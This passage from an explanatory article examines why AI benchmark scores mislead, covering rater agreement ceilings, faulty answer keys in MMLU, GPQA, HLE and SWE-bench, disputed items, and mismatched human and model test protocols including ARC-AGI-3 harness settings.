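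highest possible correlation = √(k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Here two people agree at only about r = 0.13, so even when scored against a single rating, a model could reach nearly three times that level.

The formula assumes that each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise. Under the same assumption, a model that knew the shared opinion would correlate at about 0.99 with the ratings in SimLex-999, where r is 0.67 and at least 36 people rated each pair. Both human figures for the dataset, 0.67 and 0.78, are far lower. The true ceiling is probably somewhat below 0.99, since people also differ in systematic ways, but a model that scored 0.771 may still have had room to improve by about 0.2 when it appeared to have almost none.

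Adding raters does not make a ceiling universal. The researchers who studied street safety caution that their ceiling limits agreement with the population that supplied the ratings, "and not with some idealised universal perceiver". A different population could favour a different answer to the same item. A model that outscored a super-annotator would have predicted the views of the people behind the answer key better than a sample of their peers could. On items where most of those people are mistaken, the model would score points by giving the same wrong answer.

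## Wrong answer keys and disputed items

Some of the points that a model still misses may come from label errors, which are items whose reference answer is wrong, so a correct answer earns nothing. Others may come from disputed items, on which careful people defend different answers, so any single key marks some reasonable answers wrong. The second premise, that the missed points are the model's own mistakes, would be false for points lost in either way.

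### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the key is wrong on six of them. A model that answers every question correctly will score only 94%. The six missing points all come from errors in the key.

A model that scores 97% on the same test must have given the key's wrong answer at least three times. In general, if the key is wrong on a share e of the items, a model with a score S above 1 − e must have given the key's wrong answer on at least S − (1 − e) of all the items. The model may have memorised the published key, learned from other texts that repeat the error, or made the same mistake as the question writer.

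Two models with the same score below the cap can have made different numbers of real mistakes. A model that scores 90% on this test may have answered from 84 to 96 questions correctly, depending on how many of the answer key's wrong entries it matched.

RACE, a 2017 reading test taken from English exams for Chinese school pupils, used this reasoning to set its ceiling at 94.5%, the share of questions estimated by hand to be valid, meaning unambiguous and correctly keyed. Crowdworkers scored only 73.3%. The share of valid questions is a better guide to the highest attainable score than the crowdworkers' result, but it is slightly too low, because guessing among the four options on the invalid 5.5% would add about 1.4 points.

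### Faulty questions in MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, which its creators collected from free online sources. To find out how many questions were faulty, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each subject. The experts worked through three checks:

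1. Are the question and its options clear?
2. Is exactly one option correct?
3. Is that option the one in the key?

Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 MMLU questions they checked. Because the subjects differ in size, they reweighted the results and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. If every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a model that was always right would score about 93.5%. Leading models have passed 90%, so much of their remaining distance from 100% may be due to errors in the test.

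The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer in the key. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology with a score of 57%, but tied for first with 93% when Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without errors.

If a model that was always right lost a point on every faulty virology question, it would score 43%, yet the leading models scored about 60%. Many faults do not change the mark, because a badly worded question can still have the right answer in the key. Subtracting the share of faulty questions from 100% therefore gives too low a ceiling, and a score above it does not prove that a model memorised the answers.

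Gema and colleagues found possible signs of memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. The law results have a simpler explanation. Many questions do not say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes American law will usually give the expected answer. The evidence for memorisation is stronger in formal logic, where many keys are plainly wrong. In one question, the key counts one formula as correct and another as wrong, although the two differ only in their brackets and mean the same thing.

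The experts did not always agree about which questions were faulty. Their kappa was 1.0 in formal logic but 0.64 in human sexuality, so the error rate an audit finds can depend on who carries it out.

### GPQA's experts and its last few points

GPQA contains 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts to be hard to answer with a web search. Other experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field, scored 65%. Sources often also report a figure of 74%, but they give conflicting explanations for it. LabIndex, a website that summarises benchmarks, describes it as the experts' score after discounting clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead attributes the increase to questions the experts identified as flawed.

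GPQA attributes the nine-point difference between its two expert scores to mistakes by the experts, so the difference is not an estimate of label errors. Expert mistakes are a reason to raise the human score, whereas flawed questions are a reason to lower the maximum score a model can be expected to reach.

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, this subset includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter should remove most wrong keys, since a wrong key would remain only if both experts made the same mistake as the question writer. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that about 8% of the Diamond questions may be invalid, according to LabIndex.

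The 8% estimate would make about 16 questions suspect. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests models independently, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, so the model missed about seven questions. Even if all seven were suspect, it must have matched the answer key on at least nine of the 16, while guessing would have matched about four. It may have learned the expected answers, or many of the suspect questions may have usable keys. The 8% estimate is too rough to show which explanation is right.

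Either way, there are too few sound questions left among the misses to separate the best models. Epoch AI now calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

The same results page lists the experts' 65% next to the Diamond scores, although that figure is for the full set of 448 questions. LabIndex gives 81.3% for experts on Diamond. That number probably overstates their ability, because the Diamond questions were selected partly based on the experts' own answers.

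### Humanity's Last Exam after its first clean-up

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was a response to high scores on tests like MMLU. It has 2,500 expert-level questions in many fields. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page records that the organisers settled on this number in April 2025, after removing every error that the public had correctly reported in a bug bounty programme. They also removed questions easily answered by searching the web. Model scores stayed about the same after these removals.

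Later audits found many more errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 text-only, multi-step physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered every question correctly would score about 84% on this sample. With only 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 9% to 23%, and physics may not be typical of the whole exam.

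In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the worked explanation separately. Several AI models then made eight attempts at each question, and the team's own experts weighed all this evidence. Where they found a fault they could repair, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final reviewer chose between them or combined them.

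| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some of the revised questions had faults only in the worked explanation, which is not scored, so the table does not show that three-quarters of the answers are wrong. The models' scores give a better estimate of how many questions had a revised problem or answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38.04 points on those questions and by 9.95 points on the full text-only set. If its accuracy on the other questions did not change, those with a revised problem or answer make up 9.95 ÷ 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation for six other models gives between 24% and 29%.

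About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore needed a repair that could affect the score. Some repairs only fixed notation, so the original ceiling was probably higher than 74%. Errors among the uncertain questions would lower the ceiling.

The repairs may also have favoured the models. After revision, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 47% on the repaired questions and 36% on the whole set, and most of the other models also scored higher on the repaired questions, by smaller margins. The team used disagreement between models and the key to help find suspect questions, and used models' answers as supporting evidence for repairs. This could have moved the new key towards answers that models tend to give, although the repaired questions may instead be easier.

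Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company ranks models, now lists the full Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as a legacy test. The company instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. Because this smaller, filtered set has its own ceiling, the remaining room for improvement on it is not comparable with that on the full exam.

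### Coding tests that reject working programs

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. In each one, a model gets a description of a problem in an open-source Python project and must change the code to fix it. Hidden tests take the place of an answer key, and a solution earns credit only if it passes all of them. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate task to screen out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

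OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, turned out to have serious faults:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demand one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
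- In 18.8%, the tests check features that the description leaves out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, and the other 418 tasks were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the headroom would have been 2.7 points instead of the apparent 19.1.

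Models can pass this ceiling if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning correctly mentioned that the parameter might have been added around Django 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions from memory. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

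OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

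If nobody could solve the broken tasks, the ceiling would be about 70%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. Part of the explanation is that some tests are too lenient and pass incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%. Without those tasks, 23–25% of the benchmark has faults that should lower scores, which gives a ceiling of 75–77%. The best score is still higher, so models must sometimes meet unstated requirements. They could do this by inferring a project's conventions from its code or by remembering the published solution. OpenAI found some memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, but less than in SWE-bench Verified.

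### Audits that check only the misses

The easiest way to find label errors is to recheck the questions that models get wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) does this for statistics exams, manually reviewing each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams.

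The method cannot find a wrong key that models agree with. Suppose again that the key is wrong on six of 100 questions. A model correctly answers the 94 questions with correct keys and four of the others, but gives the key's wrong answer on the last two. It scores 96%. If researchers recheck only its four misses, they will correct those four keys, and its score will rise to 100%. Its true accuracy is 98%, but its two mistakes still count as correct.

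OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same limitation, since it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. It could reveal tests that were too strict but was unlikely to reveal ones that were too lenient. Gema and colleagues avoided the problem by checking randomly chosen questions, but they had to review thousands of sound ones.

In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 popular benchmarks thoroughly enough that a reliable model should score 100%, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Leading models of the time still made mistakes on some of the easy problems, including school-level arithmetic. On the original tests, these mistakes were hard to tell apart from errors in the answer key.

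### Items with no single right answer

Correcting the answer key does not fix every bad item. One HLE question on Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives, requires solvers to assume a maximum number of cycles. The key is based on 10⁷, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* notes that 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. Changing the key to 10⁶ would only penalise solvers who assumed 10⁷ instead. The organisers could state the limit in the question or accept both answers.

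A disputed answer can be hard to tell from a wrong one. Zhai and colleagues corrected a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because different hardware routines produce small numerical differences. The revised answer is 100%, as the theory predicts, but an engineer who had measured the rate could still defend the original answer.

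Items with wrong or disputed answers are common in Natural Questions. Four experts, who had written the annotation guidelines, checked 139 long answers for Kwiatkowski and colleagues. They first judged each answer alone, then met to settle their disagreements. They repeated the process for short answers.

| Verdict | Definition | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right beyond reasonable doubt | 59% | 51% |
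| Correct but debatable | Could satisfy a reasonable person, but also leaves room for reasonable doubt | 31% | 33% |
| Wrong | No convincing evidence that it is right | 10% | 16% |

Kwiatkowski and colleagues considered debatable answers useful, but thought an annotator could justifiably mark or omit them. When more than 80% of the 25 annotators found a long answer, the experts overwhelmingly judged it correct, and when fewer than 20% did, it tended to be wrong. Most of the cases in between were debatable answers.

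The scoring rule still accepts only one kind of response to each question, either an answer or "no answer". Suppose that half of all annotators would mark a debatable answer and half would mark none. About 81% of the time, at least two members of a five-person panel would mark it, so the key would usually require an answer. A second panel's key would conflict with the first on about 30% of such questions, even though nobody on either panel made a mistake.

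Annotators can also agree that a page contains an answer but mark different passages for it. For a question about the substance in a light bulb's filament, they marked seven different passages about tungsten wire.

Other work from about the same time showed that carelessness does not fully explain such disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) collected 50 ratings for each of roughly 500 sentence pairs, in a task like Bowman and colleagues'. Disagreements often persisted when they added more raters or gave raters more context. ChaosNLI (2020) collected 100 labels per item and found that models did very well where people agreed, but little better than chance where people were most divided. AmbigQA (2020) found that more than half of the questions it sampled from Natural Questions were themselves ambiguous, and asked systems to give every plausible answer, with a clearer version of the question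 for each.

### Separating slips from settled opinions

A split vote can contain both real disagreement and mistakes. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed a way to separate the two. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. Any other label from that person counts as noise. The method has three steps:

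1. Estimate how often people depart from their primary labels, using items that the same person labelled more than once. If a dataset has no repeated items, use a statistical approximation.
2. Use that rate to estimate how many people hold each primary label on each item.
3. Compare the system's prediction with every person's primary label instead of with the majority's.

A simplified example shows how the correction works. Suppose people depart from their primary label 10% of the time. Two answers by the same person to the same item will then differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), which researchers can observe. If 34% of the labels on a comment are "toxic", and t is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", then

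0.34 = 0.9 × t + 0.1 × (1 − t)

and t is 0.30. Slips account for only a small part of the minority here. If just 10% of the labels were "toxic", t would be 0, and slips would explain all of the apparent disagreement.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to toxic comment detection. They found that even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority label correctly would have an AUC of only 0.73 (1 is perfect) against people's primary labels. Developers had reported AUCs of up to 0.95, which made the task seem nearly solved. On object recognition, where people mostly agree, the method made little difference.

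A better classifier of the same kind cannot recover the 22 points lost in the fall from 0.95 to 0.73, because the 0.73 belongs to a classifier that already matches the majority on every comment. Gordon and colleagues suggest calculating this classifier's score before collecting a full dataset. If it is low, designers can try to define the task more clearly or plan for contested decisions. Clearer definitions may not be enough, since they cite a study in which defining hate speech did little to improve agreement.

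### Scoring against the spread of answers

Another option is to ask a model to predict how people's answers divide. Suppose 60% of people would answer "yes" to an item and 40% "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% and one that gives it 100% both get full marks for accuracy, because "yes" is the majority's answer. Researchers can tell them apart by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares, which *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) calls total variation. The total is 0 for the first model and 0.4 + 0.4, or 0.8, for the second.

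Gordon and colleagues object that a model can score perfectly on such a measure and still disappoint its users. A website must either remove a comment or leave it up, and 40% of users may disagree with its decision. Comparing a model's predictions with the spread of opinions shows how well it understands what people think. Finding out how many people would accept its decisions requires comparing those decisions with individual opinions.

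Scoring against the spread of ratings also changes the ceiling. The best possible distance is 0, but even a model that predicts the true shares will rarely reach it, because researchers see only a sample of ratings and the sample rarely matches those shares. The table shows the average distance for the 60/40 item when a model predicts the true shares and when it predicts an even split.

| Ratings per item | Predicts 60/40 | Predicts 50/50 |
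|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

With five ratings, a perfect model seems to be 0.33 away from the target, and a worse model is only slightly further away. Someone who took 0 as the best achievable distance would wrongly conclude that the perfect model could still improve a great deal.

### How many ratings an item needs

Most datasets have one to five ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) tested whether that is enough to show reliably that one model is better than another. No dataset had enough ratings to test this directly, so they simulated raters whose answers followed the patterns in real data, including 107,620 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They also simulated two models, one that matched the raters' distribution and one that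 differed from it by a known amount.

Homan and colleagues found that even five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, a test based on the average error needed at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between models. Researchers with a fixed budget could often do better by collecting more ratings on fewer items, in some cases up to 100 per item. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

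Pandita and colleagues extended the work to items with separate categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". Their results again depended on the measure:

| Dataset | Accuracy: total ratings needed | Ratings per item | Total variation: total ratings needed | Ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
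| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |

Spending the budget on more items is usually best for accuracy, but the smallest workable budgets for total variation used far more than ten ratings per item.

Designers should not copy these numbers directly. At 120 ratings per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only about eight comments, too few to represent everything that people write online. Eight can be enough in the simulation because it draws all items from one simple distribution and makes the weaker model worse in the same general way throughout. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected data. When they looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead of the clearest significance tests, ten or fewer ratings per item were usually best for total variation. It is safer to conclude that five ratings are too few to measure how people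 divide on an item, and that designers should not give up a varied set of items to get more ratings.

### What each repair does to headroom

Correcting the answer key fixes an error, but on a disputed item it replaces one defensible answer with another. Disputed items need a different target, such as several accepted answers, the share of people who agree, or the full spread of opinion. Treating an error as a dispute is also harmful, because a model then loses points for giving no weight to a wrong answer.

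The choice affects both the ceiling and the model's score. Suppose a test has 100 items:

- 74 are clear and have the right key. The model answers 70 of them correctly.
- Six have a wrong key. The model gives the right answer to five, and on the sixth makes a mistake that does not match the key.
- On 20, people divide 60 to 40 between two defensible answers, and the key records one person's choice. The model always gives the more popular answer and matches the key on 12 of them, as expected.

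| Scoring | Ceiling | Model's score | Headroom | Distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 86 | 82 | 4 | 18 |
| Six wrong answers corrected | 92 | 87 | 5 | 13 |
| Corrected, with both answers accepted on disputed items | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Corrected, with credit for the share of people who agree | 92 | 87 | 5 | 13 |

The model makes five real mistakes. One of them doesn't show up under the original key, because an always-correct model would lose that point too. All five show up once the key is corrected, but the score stays far from 100 because of the disputed items, where even the best possible predictor would lose some points (the Bayes error). Accepting both answers removes that loss, but the test then no longer measures whether a model can identify the answer most people prefer. In the last row, eight of the 13 missing points come from differences between people, so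 no single answer could earn them.

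## Whether people and models took the same test

The third premise is that people and models took the same test under the same protocol, meaning the same time, tools, instructions, practice and number of attempts. If the protocols differ, two scores on identical items may not be comparable, because a change of protocol can move either score by more than the gap between them.

### Human scores for GLUE and SuperGLUE

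In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues traced how researchers had obtained the human scores for SuperGLUE's eight main tasks and two diagnostic sets. The methods varied from task to task:

| Task | Items people answered | How researchers scored people | Hourly pay | People | Best system, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 300 | Average of individual scores | Unknown | 80.0 | 77.7 |
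| MultiRC | 166, the whole test set | Majority vote of four | Unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE | 500 | Majority vote of five | $17.00 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD | Test set | One worker's answer | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| BoolQ | 100 | Majority vote of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| COPA | 100 | Majority vote of five | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

The four sets missing from the table followed the same method as BoolQ and COPA. The best systems outscored people on six of the ten sets.

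Systems answered every test item, while people usually answered a small sample. A random sample favours neither side, but a small one makes the human score imprecise. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people answered 100 items, or 3% of the test set. Their score of 89.0 has a standard error of about 3 points, almost as large as the best system's lead over them.

Other differences put people at a disadvantage on WiC, though they still scored higher than the systems. WiC scored people individually, while the other tasks combined their answers by vote, which usually gives a higher score. The people who took WiC also had no special training in word meanings and did not see a list of each word's senses. The researchers left out the list to imitate a system with no training data, although the systems on the leaderboard did have training data.

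Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that low pay contributed to the gap on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but the tasks differ in many ways besides pay, and systems also beat the BoolQ workers, who earned more than six times as much. Testing the idea would require paying different groups different rates for the same items.

The human score for RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, comes from Nangia and Bowman's GLUE study. Workers read guidelines and labelled 20 practice items, and only those who got at least 65% right could continue. Nangia and Bowman called their GLUE estimate conservative because the workers were not experts and had to learn each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The systems had learned from each task's full training set.

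The estimate is a conservative measure of what people could do with more practice, but it probably overstates how well one typical worker would do, because the practice round screened out weak workers and the majority vote removed many individual mistakes.

Practice also helps models. ChatGPT, tested without any examples of the tasks, scored 64.6 on WiC and 85.2 on RTE, far below the best systems that had trained on them. The models differed in other ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of training. But the systems that beat people on SuperGLUE had trained specifically for its tasks and were compared with people who were new to them.

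The time allowed also varies between human tests. The first version of SQuAD advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes and paid $9 an hour. SQuAD 2.0 suggested a minute per question and paid $10.50 an hour. Readers can't tell from the published scores what effect the extra time had, because the first version's score comes from single answers and SQuAD 2.0's comes from a vote.

### The same images under four viewing conditions

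To measure the effect of a protocol, researchers have to keep the items fixed and change only the conditions. Kang, Wang and colleagues did this in *HumanVQA* for visual question answering (VQA), in which people or models answer questions about images. They drew 96 items at random from each of ten benchmark sets, 960 in all, and reduced each item to the correct answer and one wrong one. A hundred people online and 20 in person answered 240 items each, divided among four viewing conditions. The accuracy figures are for the online group:

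| Condition | Time to view the image | When the question first appeared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Free viewing | No limit | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | No limit | Before the image | 81.0% |

The 14-point gap between the worst and best conditions grew to 24.4 points on the RealWorldQA benchmark. Seeing the question first added 5.2 points when people could look for as long as they liked, but only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds. Image size mattered less, and accuracy varied by 2.7 points between widths of 2.5 and 6.7 inches.

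Kang and colleagues gave the same items to 20 models. Thirteen outscored the people who had just a glimpse, but only six outscored the people doing a guided search. Whether the other seven appear better than people depends only on the viewing conditions. Guided search is the fairest of the four comparisons, since a model gets the question along with the image and has no limit on viewing time.

Most VQA papers do not give enough information to tell whether people and models took the same test. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports, 49 of which had a human baseline. Of those 49, 28 did not give the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for its annotators, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been done carefully, but readers cannot reconstruct their protocols from the reports.

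Three of the ten benchmarks had a single published human accuracy score to compare with the new results:

| Benchmark | Published human score | Guided search in *HumanVQA* |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| MMVP | 95.7 | 82.5 |
| V\* | 98.95 | 60.6 |

Guessing between two options gives 50% on average, so a score of 60.6% on V\* suggests that people found the answer to only about a fifth of the questions and guessed on the rest.

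The published and new scores are only roughly comparable, because the published scores cover every item in its original format, while the new ones cover 96 items per benchmark with two options each. Having only two options should have made the test easier, so the change of format does not explain the lower new scores. On MMVP, the difference also looks smaller than it is, because the published score counts only pairs in which someone answered both questions correctly.

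The screen is a likelier explanation for V\*, whose questions are about small details in large images. Participants saw images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. On one V\* item, no more than two of five people answered correctly in any condition, but 13 of the 14 models that read the image and question together did. Kang and colleagues therefore warn against treating guided search as the upper limit of human performance. Every model they tested correctly answered at least 32 items that most guided-search participants missed.

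To check the effect of the answer format, they had 33 more people answer 192 of the items with their original two to five options:

| Condition | Two options | Original options |
|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| Cued glimpse | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Free viewing | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Guided search | 73.6% | 57.8% |

Most of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. If people know a share k of the answers and guess the rest, their expected score with n options is

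k + (1 − k) ÷ n

Guessing among the original options would score about 25%, the same as with four options. For guided search, k is then about 47% with two options and 44% with the original ones. For a glimpse, it is about 18% with two options and 21% with the original ones. People could therefore answer roughly as many questions in either format, although their scores differed by 16 to 21 points. The viewing conditions mattered in both formats. Guided-search scores were 14.4 points above glimpse scores when people chose between two answers, and 16.7 points above them when people saw the full list.

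### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles of the first two versions with 135 simple turn-based games. Players are not told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, over several levels that get harder.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, defines a score based on how few actions a player needs. For each completed level,

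level score = (human baseline ÷ player's number of actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the total. Beating the baseline earns extra credit up to a cap, but no game can score more than 100%.

The baseline comes from tests on 458 members of the public, and most games had about ten players each. ARC Prize paid each person about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished, and allowed one attempt per game. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which excludes anyone who failed.

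A typical tester would therefore score well below 100%. In ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48%.

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize contrasted people, who "can solve 100% of the environments", with AI systems that scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* pointed out that these figures are on different scales. The human 100% means that at least two people finished each game, while the models' scores measure efficiency. On the same scale, people were still far ahead, but by perhaps 48 points rather than almost 100.

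ARC Prize says a score of 100% means matching or beating the baseline on every level. This description is slightly too strict, because extra credit on some levels can make up for slower play on others.

### One model with several scores

A model plays a game through software called a harness, which passes the model each new frame, sends its action back to the game, and determines which tools and records of earlier moves it has. In July 2026, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

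OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games with this harness and got 13.3%. It then turned on two settings used in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old messages instead of deleting them. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

A more elaborate harness raised the same model's score on the public games to 95.35%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reran any game on which the model scored below 80 with higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, whereas the human testers had one attempt. ARC Prize has not verified the score.

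ARC Prize originally kept special harnesses out of its official scores because a harness may contain its designers' insights. Its paper describes an early trial in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then ran them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without one. The model could therefore play the first kind of game when given a suitable strategy, but the harness did not help on every game.

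OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses made for the benchmark. The article compares OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with official scores of 7.8% for the same model and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But the official scores come from 55 semi-private games, and OpenAI's comes from the 25 public ones. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder.

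Since September 2026, ARC Prize has used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the model developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long records. The table shows scores on the semi-private games:

| Date | Model | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider Adapter |
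|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page confirms every score in the last column and the two from July. The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. The results page does not name the harness used for each score, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the Standard harness.

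Models improved a lot in nine months under either harness, but comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Under the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

GPT-6 Astra's results also show how much a harness can affect what looks like a difference in reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's Standard score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium to maximum. TNW reports that it scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. The 99.9% adapter run cost about $19,000, and the 62.7% Standard run cost about $26,000.

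The Standard harness gives all models the same interface, so it is better for ranking them against one another. The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because people remember their plans from one move to the next. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Several differences between people and models remain even with the adapter:

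- People look at a coloured picture, while models receive each frame as text.
- Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can plan at length between moves without lowering its score. People had to fit several games into 90 minutes.
- The $5 bonus rewarded people for finishing a game, whatever the number of moves. Testers who knew that efficiency mattered might have set a harder baseline.
- The testers had never seen the games. The semi-private games are hidden from developers, but a model could have trained on similar ones.

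Models seem to have had similar training with the earlier versions. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numerical code for colours while solving a puzzle from those versions, although its instructions didn't mention the code.

Matching people's efficiency also does not show that a model plays as they do. Discussing ARC-AGI-3, *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that human-like efficiency should not define good reasoning and that even similar sequences of moves can come from different ideas about the rules.

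### When a human score only shows that items are solvable

Kang and colleagues say the differences they found do not diminish the original work, because the three published scores were meant only to show that people could do the tasks.

People should have favourable conditions when their scores are used to judge whether a benchmark's questions can be solved. A question about a tiny detail can still be sound if people miss the detail on a small screen, so the published human score of 98.95 on V\* may be better evidence of solvability than the 60.6 from *HumanVQA*.

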